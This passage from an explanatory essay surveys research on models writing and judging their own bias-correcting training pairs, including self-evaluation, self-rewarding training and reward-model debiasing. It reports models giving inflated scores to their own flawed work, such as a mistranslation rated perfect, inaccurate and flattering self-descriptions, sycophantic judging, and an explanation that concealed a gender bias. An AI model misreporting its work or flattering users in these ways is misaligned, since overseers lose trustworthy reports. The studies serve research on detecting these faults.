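The case for leakage is less direct, because it rests on studies of other kinds of writing. One study, *Beyond PII* (2025), tested whether ChatGPT could rewrite short personal comments so that a reader could no longer infer some attribute of the writer. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% of the texts. In one comment, the writer was glad to have done an MBA. One person who tried to hide the writer's education changed "MBA" to "my degree", which worked. Another deleted "career-wise" but left "MBA". A rewrite can change the text and still leave in the part that reveals the attribute, much as the assistant can drop "definitely" and still state a diagnosis as certain.

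For overconfidence, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares how sure a model's wording sounds with how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. On its measure, 0.5 means that the two are unrelated, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. If an assistant writes the "measured" half in its usual manner, its hedges will therefore have little to do with how unsure it is, and it will add "probably" to some claims that don't need it while leaving others that do unhedged.

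A model may also carry its general style into both halves of a contrast pair. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports that models wrote fairly well in a range of genres, but most drifted towards certain shared styles. Newer and larger models were not necessarily better at matching human style. If these shared styles include an assured, explanatory manner, asking for a "measured" answer may change little besides the vocabulary.

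The model probably would not notice a bias in its own text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models mostly failed to recognise text they had written, often because they almost never identified any text as their own. Their guesses about which of ten models had written a passage were close to chance. Other researchers have reported self-recognition above chance, so the question is open. Even a model that can recognise its own prose may not spot a particular fault in it.

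Leakage is not inevitable, though. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* describes a way to set how uncertain an answer should sound before writing it. The researchers measured how much the model's answers to a question varied in meaning and sorted the results into five levels. A stronger model such as GPT-5 then wrote responses at the assigned level, and the original model was trained on them. The stronger model doesn't have to judge how much doubt to express, which also helps with placement. But the measurement still comes from the original model's own answers. If the assistant always attributes yellow leaves to nitrogen, its answers will hardly vary, and the procedure will assign high confidence to a diagnosis that may be wrong.

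### What models can report about their own behaviour

Coverage would be less of a problem if developers could rely on a model to list its own faults. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested something close to this in *Strangers to Themselves*, using 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) and nine evaluations of behaviour such as flattery, lying under pressure and demographic bias. For flattery, they measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in each exam subject when the user pushed back, then asked the model to predict those rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates would mean that they rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 would mean no relation.

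| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact test questions | 0.35 |
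| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better a guide to its behaviour than asking it about AI agents in general, and other models' answers about themselves were at least as good. The word "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviour, models given a description estimated their own rates to be about 0.15 lower than a generic agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject.

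The most capable models were not clearly better at describing themselves, although the uncertainty was wide enough to hide a modest advantage. The test was also harder to pass on some evaluations than others. For example, largely the same exam subjects are difficult for all models, so a general picture leaves out little about any one model's ability.

A model's list of its own faults can still be useful. Overconfidence, flattery and padding are well-known faults of AI assistants, so a model that knows a lot about assistants in general could list them even if it hasn't noticed them in itself. It is more likely to miss a fault peculiar to itself, and the developer has no obvious reason to ask it about such a fault rather than ask another model. Asking about AI assistants in general would at least avoid some of the self-flattery.

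Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reached a similar result with a questionnaire about habits specific to language models, such as needless disclaimers. The models' descriptions of themselves barely correlated with 151 people's ratings of their actual responses (0.09 on average). Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, perhaps because length is easy to notice. On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated more strongly with model judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18), so two models can evidently agree about a behaviour without either matching what people see.

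The best evidence on the other side comes from models that researchers trained to have a particular habit. Betley and colleagues reported in January 2025 that such models could describe the habit even though no training example had described it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the tests in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), using very light training that adjusted a single layer. A model trained to take risky gambles described itself correctly in all of its responses, and one trained to write insecure code did so in 85%. In a word game where the model had to make its partner say a secret target word, the figures were 66% for one word and 56% for another.

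These are real successes, but the questioner had already picked the relevant feature, and the model only had to identify which end of it applied. In one case, the questioner told the model that it had been trained to behave in a particular way when choosing between two lotteries, and asked which way. In another, the questioner asked whether it wrote secure or insecure code. Such questions are useful for confirming a suspected bias, but they don't solve the coverage problem. The ability was also specific to the task. Bozoukov and colleagues could reproduce it by adding one steering vector to the model's activations, but a vector from the gambling task produced correct self-descriptions only 18% to 22% of the time on the coding task.

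Models can also learn to predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own hypothetical answers, and these models predicted them better than other models trained on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, and the models' self-predictions also improved, but only on the kind of question used in training. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so a model could end up describing what it used to do.

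A model may know more about a decision it has just made than about its general habits. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer questions and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how each would answer a similar question, with and without the explanation. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, that figure fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. So the models have some self-knowledge, but another model's explanation provided most of the benefit.

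Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to either let a car drive on and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve and kill the men. The two versions form a contrast pair that exposes a gender bias, but a reader of GPT-5.2's first explanation would have had no reason to write the second version.

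### Naming a bias and writing without it

A model can get better at writing text free of a bias without getting better at naming the bias. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of dishes for which it avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. When asked to list what it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, it named an average of 0.48 of the five before training, 0.16 after training on corrected recipes and 0.07 after reinforcement learning. Adding 20 examples that spelled out the full list did not help.

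The model could still say which ingredients it would use in a given dish. Its answers matched its recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for guesses based on how often it avoided each ingredient overall. That comparison is hard to interpret because the model left out garlic only 19% of the time in this part of the study, which doesn't fit with 90% compliance. The drop in listing is clearer, but it comes from one small model and an easily detected habit.

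The opposite case is more common when a model writes the pairs meant to correct its own bias. The model can name the fault but still commits it. Bozoukov and colleagues' coding model called its own code insecure, but they did not test whether it could write a secure version on request. That would depend on its knowledge of security as well as its knowledge of itself. The tomato assistant might agree that it tends to be overconfident. To write the better answer, it also has to know the other causes of yellow leaves, have some idea how common each is, and promise no more from the feed than that uncertainty allows.

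## When the same model also judges the pairs, and the cycle repeats

A judge that shares the assistant's bias can approve pairs that teach nothing, like the assistant's tomato pair, and may also discard or reverse pairs that would have corrected the bias. If the developer trains on the results and repeats the process, the next round starts with a model trained on those mistakes.

### What a biased judge does to a pair

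Suppose a judge scores answers out of ten. Each score is what the answer deserves under the developer's standard, plus a bonus for sounding certain:

judge's score = deserved score + b × certainty

Certainty runs from 0 to 1, and b is the size of the judge's bias. In an illustrative example, a measured tomato answer deserves a 6 and has a certainty of 0.3, while an overconfident one deserves a 5 and has a certainty of 0.9. The measured answer is one point better, but the overconfident answer's bonus is larger by 0.6 × b.

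| Size of bias (b) | Score of measured answer | Score of overconfident answer | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | Right order |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.9 | Right order, smaller margin |
| 1.67 | 6.5 | 6.5 | Tie |
| 3 | 6.9 | 7.7 | Reversed order |

If the model's bias toward overconfident answers is small when it judges a pair, training on that pair still corrects the assistant as intended. If the bias makes the two answers tie, a self-rewarding system like the one Yuan and colleagues built discards the pair, and the developer loses an example that would have helped. If the bias is large, the model chooses the overconfident answer, and training makes the assistant more certain.

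The assistant's own tomato pair fails differently because both answers have a certainty of 0.9. They get the same bonus, so the judge passes the pair with a label based on something else, such as tone.

A biased judge makes most of its errors on pairs whose answers are close in quality. If the measured answer were three points better instead of one, b would have to exceed 5 to reverse the order. Training may therefore correct obvious overconfidence while rewarding the subtler kind, which is harder for users to notice.

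By the same arithmetic, if a judge adds two points to everything it wrote, and it wrote both answers in a pair, their ranking stays the same. A uniform bonus can change the ranking only when one of the answers came from another source. The judge distorts a ranking of its own answers only if it overrates some of them more than others.

### How far models overrate their own work

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, defined self-bias as the average gap between the score a model gives its own output and the score that output deserves:

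self-bias = average of (model's own score − true score)

They measured self-bias mainly on translation into English. The model listed the errors in its translation, which lost one point for each minor error and five for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. Self-bias could therefore range from −25 to 25, with positive values meaning the model overrated itself. The model then used its list of errors to revise the translation, and kept the revision only if it gave the revision a higher score. It repeated this for ten rounds.

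A graduate student scored translations from Yoruba by comparing them with a reference translation. For each of three models, the student scored 50 examples from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth.

| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. In one case, the speaker in the original had four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated this as four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the student scored the translation −11. Two revisions later, the wording had changed slightly, but the translation still described four rats that had developed diabetes. The student scored it −11 again, but GPT-4 gave it 0, a perfect score.

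Some of the growth in the table follows from the procedure. If translations don't improve, and the loop accepts only revisions that the model scores higher, the gap has to widen. Even a judge that made purely random errors would show some growth. The models also didn't become more biased, since nobody retrained them between rounds. The values before revision are better evidence of a bias, because the loop had not yet selected any revisions.

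General leniency doesn't seem to explain those values. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Gemini score 100 translations by a separate translation system, both models scored them too low on average. The models then paraphrased the same translations in their own style and rated the paraphrases as improvements, though most were worse. This test took its true scores from an automatic metric, not a person.

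The human check is small, with one annotator and one language pair. The automatic metric also showed inflation across six models and four source languages, with 100 sentences in each language. But all of these models are now several generations old. The newer studies below measure whether models find errors, not how much they inflate their scores, so they don't show how much of this inflation remains in newer models.

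Another experiment more closely resembles how self-rewarding systems build preference pairs. Three open models each wrote several translations of a sentence and kept the one it scored highest.

| Translations to choose from | DeepSeekMoE 16B | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

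If a model had overrated all its translations equally, the one it scored highest would have been the best one, and self-bias would have stayed level. The rise means the models overrated some translations more than others, which distorts rankings. Random scoring errors would also make self-bias rise, because the translation with the top score out of 32 was probably overrated by chance. In training, though, only a consistent preference pushes the model in the same direction every time.

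There are signs of a consistent preference. Over the rounds of revision, the Yoruba translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini became more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic measure, but they were no more accurate. This resembles the assistant's calmer tomato answer, which reads better but makes the same mistake.

Models also seem to have trouble judging near misses. In another task, models had to write a text using about 30 given concepts and then list any they had left out. GPT-4's first attempts included every concept about 40% of the time, compared with about 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet GPT-4 overrated its early attempts more. Xu and colleagues explain that GPT-4 had usually left out only a few concepts and had trouble spotting which. An answer that leaves out one cause of yellow leaves could be hard to judge for the same reason.

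Accurate feedback from outside helped a great deal. A separate model, InstructScore, which had access to the reference translation, gave the translating model the location, type and severity of each error, but not how to fix it. All three models' translations then improved over five rounds. In the mouse example, GPT-4 produced an almost correct sentence after two revisions. It could already write a better translation, but its own assessments hadn't shown that one was needed.

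InstructScore was given the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a second model without it would do as well. For the tomato question, the equivalent would be a judge given a plant specialist's list of the causes of yellow lower leaves and how common each one is.

### The same error in someone else's message

A model may also miss an error that it is able to recognise, just because of where the error appears. To test this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in two positions. In one version, the user's message contained the error, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error was in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then had to continue. Tsui measured how often the model still arrived at the correct answer:

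blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, a version of Llama 8B trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 answered 90.6% of very simple questions correctly when the error was the user's, but only 46.2% when the error was in its own answer. Its blind spot was 1 − 46.2/90.6, or 49%. The average blind spot among 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

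The models clearly had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no further training, shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to the examples that developers use to train chat models, which rarely show anyone correcting their own mistake. In several common datasets, the typical example contains none of the words, like "wait" or "however", that often introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%, and models with built-in reasoning had little or no blind spot.

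Tsui also built a steering vector from the two versions of each question. These make an unusually clean contrast pair because they differ only in whose turn contains the error. Pushing the activations of two small models towards the version with the error in the user's turn made them correct more of the errors in their own answers. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

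However, the 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui planted. When models were shown errors they had made themselves, presented as the user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They had the knowledge to catch at least that share, and it is unclear whether they had the knowledge to catch the rest. Still, we would expect a much lower rate if many of a model's natural errors come from its beliefs, because presenting an error as someone else's doesn't change the belief behind it.

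A model that judges contrast pairs usually reads two finished answers in a grading prompt, so the answers are already in the user's position. This blind spot should therefore matter less, and any remaining bias probably has another source.

### What a fresh session can and cannot fix

The earlier conversation may also bias a model's review of its own work. If the model reviews a document in the session where it wrote it, its instructions, drafts and reasoning are still in the context, and these may make its choices look justified. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether starting a new session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, and then reviewed them under four conditions.

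The results use F1, a score that is high only if the review finds most of the planted errors and raises few false alarms.

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, with only the finished piece | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request as well | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

A review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), where false alarms made up a larger share of what the model flagged. It was not clearly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). This is some evidence for opening a new session when a developer wants a second review.

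Even the narrower result calls for caution, because the reviews were in Korean in the original session and in English in the new one. This difference could have affected both the reviews and how their findings were matched to the planted errors. Song also excluded one of three runs of the single same-session review because its records might not have been the model's unedited output. Including that run would have made the new session's advantage over a single review statistically significant.

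The low scores are more informative than the differences between them. The model found only 27.1% of the planted errors in a new session and 28.3% in a single review in the original session. For important omissions, the figures were 19% and 20%. Starting a new session did not help the model notice what was missing, and the problem with the tomato answer is a missing cause.

A model can miss an error because of the conversation around it. Changing the conversation, or adding a word like "Wait", may be enough to fix this. But a model can also miss an error because the text meets the model's own standard. If the assistant treats yellow lower leaves as a sign of too little nitrogen, it will do the same in a new session and judge the answer correct again. The self-bias that Xu and colleagues measured seems to be at least partly of this second kind. When scoring a revision, the model was given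 only the latest translation and not the earlier rounds, yet it still overrated its work.

A developer can easily check for the first problem by having the model judge the same pair in several settings, such as in a new session, with the answers attributed to someone else, and with their order swapped. If the verdict changes, the setting is affecting it. If it doesn't change, the pair may be good or the judge's standard may be wrong, and asking the same model again won't show which.

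### Code and tests as a parallel

It is hard to say exactly how certain an answer about tomatoes should sound, but anyone can run a program and check whether its output is right. A model that writes a program and then writes tests for it is doing something close to generating and judging. If it misunderstood the task, its tests may expect the same wrong output that its program gives.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty programs that models had written for three sets of programming tasks, leaving out any that failed more than half of the existing tests. They then asked the models to write new tests. A test counted as detecting the fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed it.

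The model's tests detected about 14% of the faults when the faulty program was already in the conversation as its earlier answer, and 25% when it wrote the tests in a new session from the task description alone. Showing it both the description and the program improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points over showing it the program alone. The models apparently relied on the program more than the description. Asking them to summarise the program, reason step by step or check their own tests did not close the gap.

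More tests or wider coverage of the program didn't explain the results either. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less than other tests did, yet they detected more faults. This suggests the other tests often ran the faulty part of the program but checked for the wrong result. A judge could make the same mistake with an answer about tomatoes by reading the unsupported diagnosis and then judging the rest by it.

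The models even did better with deliberately vague task descriptions than with the original description plus the faulty program. A developer could apply this to contrast pairs by having the judge write down what a good answer needs before it sees either half. For the tomato question, it might list overwatering and blight as possible causes before a confident answer about nitrogen could influence it. But this helps only if the judge knows about those causes. Even when the models didn't see the faulty program, they missed three-quarters of the faults, although the researchers had picked faults that were hard to expose.

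The experiment shows that faulty code in a conversation misleads a model, but not that the model's own faulty code misleads it more than anyone else's. Earlier work suggests that its own code misleads it less. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 older models on three sets of tasks. When the models were given a task description and a correct program, 73.9% of the tests they wrote were correct, compared with 47.1% when the program was faulty. But the models were less likely to be misled by faulty programs they had written themselves than by other faulty programs.

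This needn't conflict with Tsui's results, because the two studies varied different things. Tsui changed whose turn contained an error, regardless of who had written it. Huang and colleagues compared programs by who had written them. A model may have trouble correcting any error that appears in its own turn without being especially bad at noticing mistakes it wrote itself.

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that test suites built mainly from model-written material missed bugs in human programs far more often than bugs in model-written ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models were simply blind to their own kind of error. The errors in model-written programs were much alike, and the tests suited that narrow range better than the wide range of errors people made. A judge model may similarly be good at noticing faults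 common among models, such as padding, but poor at noticing unusual ones.

The same study also has some evidence that models overlook the same errors when writing tests as when writing programs. Models' programs passed model-written tests far more often than they passed the official tests for the same problems. Weak model-written tests may explain part of this gap, since a weak test passes faulty programs no matter who wrote them.

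Writing more tests helped less and less, because tests that resemble each other tend to miss the same bugs. Ma and colleagues approximate the effect with a formula for how many independent tests a set of similar ones is worth:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

chance of detecting a bug ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(effective number of tests)

Here n is the number of tests, p is the chance that one test detects the bug, and ρ is the average correlation between tests. Suppose p is 0.2 and ρ is 0.1. Ten tests are then equivalent to about five independent ones and detect the bug 69% of the time. A hundred are equivalent to about nine and detect it 87% of the time. No matter how many tests the model writes, they are never equivalent to more than ten independent ones, which would detect the bug 89% of the time.

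Repeated verdicts from one judge should behave in much the same way. A hundred verdicts on the tomato pair from the same model provide far less information than a hundred independent ones, and if the model hasn't learned that overwatering turns leaves yellow, they may provide no more than a single verdict would. A panel of different judges can help only to the extent that their errors differ.

Ma and colleagues got better tests by giving a model both correct and incorrect programs that people had written. With 50 tests per problem, this method detected 90.6% of people's faulty programs, compared with 81.1% for tests built from random inputs. It caught every known faulty program for 32.6% of the problems, while the random-input tests did so for 16.7%. So even when the model had human-written programs to work from, most problems had at least one faulty program that passed all the tests.

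### When the next round begins

In self-rewarding training, each round can change both how the model writes and how it judges. Suppose the model produces 100 pairs of answers that are equally good, except that one answer in each pair is slightly more certain. A careless but unbiased judge would choose the more certain answer about 50 times, and the effects would roughly cancel in training. A judge that favours certainty might choose it 60 times. The 40 choices that went the other way would cancel 40 of those, and the remaining 20 would push the model towards more certainty.

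The next round's answers then start out more certain. After a few rounds, the "measured" half of a pair may be as certain as the "overconfident" half was at the beginning. Someone who looked only at the latest pairs might not notice, because the "measured" half would still be less certain than the other.

If training also strengthens the judge's preference for certainty, the judge might choose the more certain answer 65 times in the second round, and the drift would speed up. If the preference stays the same, the drift continues for as long as the answers differ in certainty. The answers may eventually all become about equally certain, especially since Wang and colleagues found that chosen and rejected answers tend to grow more alike over the rounds. The drift would then stop, but the pairs would no longer contain anything that could reverse it.

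Keeping the judge fixed while the generator changes would stop the judge's preference from growing stronger. The assistant would still move towards whatever the judge prefers, so this would limit the problem without correcting the bias.

Developers often have the model write more answers per question so that the chosen answer in each pair is better. This makes it more likely that at least one answer is truly measured, but it also gives a biased judge more chances to find one that it overrates. Xu and colleagues found that going from four translations to eight raised Llama 2 7B's self-bias from 14.1 to 19.8. They didn't train the models on the selected translations, so it is an inference that doing so would make the next model more biased.

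The cycle also doesn't necessarily make a model worse overall. Yuan and colleagues' model improved against GPT-4 Turbo while grading its own answers, but an overall win rate can rise even as one habit gets worse.

The judge's scores are a poor way to tell whether a particular habit is getting better, because they would rise whether the assistant had learned to express doubt or to write what the judge overrates. The score GPT-4 gave the sentence about the rats went from −11 to a perfect 0 while the translation stayed just as wrong, and it took a reader with the reference translation to notice.

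## Pairs written against a bias that people have already named

When people name a bias first, the generator doesn't have to find it. Bharadwaj and colleagues started from five named habits of language models: length, structure (turning an answer into a list), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They aimed to correct reward models rather than assistants.

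The trained models were four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and they did none of the four jobs. The researchers named the biases, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the pairs, and people judged 100 test pairs for each bias. The labels in the training pairs came from an existing preference dataset. The researchers checked the corrected models against people's judgements and a general benchmark for reward models. GPT-4o's own biases could still get into the pairs it wrote.

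### Rewriting an answer twice

The simplest way to test whether a reward model overrates jargon is to compare its scores for answers with and without it, but the answers with jargon may also be longer or better informed. A cleaner test is to have a language model add jargon to an answer, changing nothing else, and compare the scores of the two versions. But language models also make other changes. GPT-4o, for example, corrects nearly every typo, whatever the task.

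Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. In the version that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The pair consists of the two rewrites, not the original answer, so both halves contain whatever changes GPT-4o tends to make to any text it rewrites.

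Reber and colleagues tested the method by estimating how much starting a film review with a vowel changes its score from a reward model. The effect should be zero. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. A review beginning "It wsa great to see" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to "It was great", the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

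This is the same subtraction that makes a shared bias drop out of training. Suppose the reward is the sum of two parts, g for the feature under test and h for anything the rewriter might alter by accident:

score with the feature − score without it = [g(with) − g(without)] + [h(first rewrite) − h(second rewrite)]

Reber and colleagues prove that the last bracket averages out to zero if the reward is a sum of this kind and each accidental change is equally likely whether the rewriter is adding the feature or removing it. The accidental changes can still vary from one rewrite to the next.

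In practice, a pair written to isolate one bias may differ in other ways too. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example from their vagueness pairs, about research on how software can ask clarifying questions. The specific answer is ordinary prose. The vague one is a list of points with headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", presumably because an instruction to touch on many aspects encourages a list. People preferred the prose, while the reward model scored the list higher. The researchers count this as a preference for vagueness, but the same reward models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of the structure pairs, so the formatting may explain much of the result.

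Rewriting twice also can't help if the rewriter misidentifies the feature. If it treats overconfidence as the use of words like "definitely", it will add the word, then remove it, and both versions will still give nitrogen as the only possible cause. The tomato company would then learn how much the word "definitely" raises the reward model's score, but not whether the model also overrates diagnoses that name only one cause.

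Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite. They recommend reading the rewrites and adjusting the instruction, and say they found the quality fairly easy to judge. That is believable for the mood of a film review, but a reader has to know about tomatoes to notice that a rewrite is missing a cause of yellow leaves.

The instructions given to the model also need checking. The appendix to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* lists the same instruction, word for word, for removing structure and for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error in the paper. But if GPT-4o really received that instruction, the supposedly unstructured answers may have kept some of their lists, and the results for structure would be hard to interpret.

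### What people and reward models preferred

The test questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that state an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The 100 vagueness questions were about language-processing research, and people wrote 78 of them. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because judging them required expertise, so those judges knew the study's purpose.

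Bharadwaj and colleagues measure skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model's choice differs from that of most people. The ideal skew is usually above zero, because people sometimes like a longer or more technical answer.

Before any correction, the reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. Averaged over the five biases, the models' rankings differed from people's in 39.4% of pairs.

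The training data seems to be part of the cause. All four reward models had trained on a public collection called Skywork, and the researchers examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer was a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. So people seemed to favour jargon slightly in the training data, yet they mostly rejected it in the test pairs. A likely reason is that jargon in ordinary data comes with other qualities, such as a better-informed answer, and which quality people preferred can't be determined from the labels used to train a reward model. In the test pairs, the presence of the biased features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'.

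### How the training pairs differed from the test pairs

For training, the researchers looked for Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed the bias. GPT-4o then added the bias to the rejected answer and left the chosen answer unchanged. The researchers made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each bias and trained the reward models on them. For the structure and jargon biases, they also mixed in some ordinary examples.

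People had already preferred the chosen answer before GPT-4o edited the rejected one, so the two answers differ in quality as well as in the bias. This weakens the correction, as it did with the better-organised tomato answer. Suppose a reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and adding jargon raises the rejected answer by 1.5 points. The factor 1 − s(0.5) is then about 0.38. If the pair were the same answer with and without jargon, the factor would be about 0.82, so training would push down the weight on jargon more than twice as hard.

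Still, there is a case for the mixed design. Pairing an answer with its own jargon-filled version assumes that the jargon made it worse, and people disagreed in about a fifth of the test pairs. The label is more likely to be right when the jargon is added to an answer that was already the worse of the two.

GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected half of each training pair, so its accidental changes appear only in that half. A reward model could therefore lower its loss by learning to give lower scores to text that reads like a GPT-4o rewrite. The test wouldn't reveal this because GPT-4o rewrote both halves of every test pair.

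### Results, and overcorrection

Training reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on the general benchmark hardly changed. The results differed greatly between biases, as shown here in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Bias | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
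| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon, which account for the whole fall in the average. The researchers also trained models on pooled pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, which reduced jargon skew to just over 23% and length skew to 45.2%. Correcting several biases at once therefore seems feasible.

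The gains are about what we would expect if training had only reduced the reward models' general preference for jargon and length. If a model's choices had no connection with people's, its miscalibration would be m + h − 2mh, where m is the model's skew and h is people's. For jargon, h is 20.9%, so lowering m from 47.5% to 21.7% would reduce miscalibration by 15.0 points. The measured fall was 17.0 points. For length, the same calculation predicts a fall of 5.0 points, and the measured fall was 3.4. The averages show little sign that the models learned when jargon or length is useful, though the intervals are wide enough to allow for some such learning.

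Reducing a preference helps only if it was already too strong. The reward models had preferred structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often than people did. Yet every training pair marked the version with the feature as the worse one. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, meaning that training pushed the preference below the level people want. Both rises are small enough to be chance, but overcorrection is a reasonable explanation. A developer could have seen the risk by measuring how often people prefer each feature before writing any training pairs.

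For sycophancy, whether the lower skew is an improvement also depends on the standard. People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time. A company that wants its assistant to match users' tastes should therefore count the lower skew as a fault, while one that considers flattery harmful even when users enjoy it should count it as progress.

GPT-4o, which wrote the pairs meant to correct sycophancy, also favoured sycophancy as a judge. The researchers tested three general-purpose models as judges, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. GPT-4o may have left some flattery in the answers it was supposed to clean, or added a kind that people don't mind. The instruction to add sycophancy also told it not to be "over the top". Because the study used GPT-4o for every pair, it can't show whether another generator would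 have written better ones.

Some researchers overcorrect on purpose. In *C2PO*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) named a set of shortcuts in advance, including social stereotypes and a tendency to judge sentences by the words they share. GPT-4o then wrote both halves of 15,388 contrast pairs. The chosen half contained objective reasoning, and the rejected half was a rewrite that used the shortcut, for instance by assuming that a doctor is male. Ordinary DPO pushes less once a model ranks a pair correctly, so Feng and colleagues added a penalty that lasts until the gap between the two halves reaches a set margin. This seems sensible for a shortcut that should have no influence, like the doctor's assumed sex, but less so for lists and agreement, because people want some of both.

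Their results also show how far training against a named bias can carry over to other tests. They trained Llama 2 13B and compared it with a version trained by DPO. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes that had also supplied material for the pairs, their model's accuracy was 97.5%, against 50.4% for the DPO version. The other two tests had supplied no material. Their model scored higher on StereoSet (67.2% against 41.8%) but not on WinoBias, which tests for gender stereotypes about occupations (49.6% against 50.7%).

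### Ten failures with benchmarks

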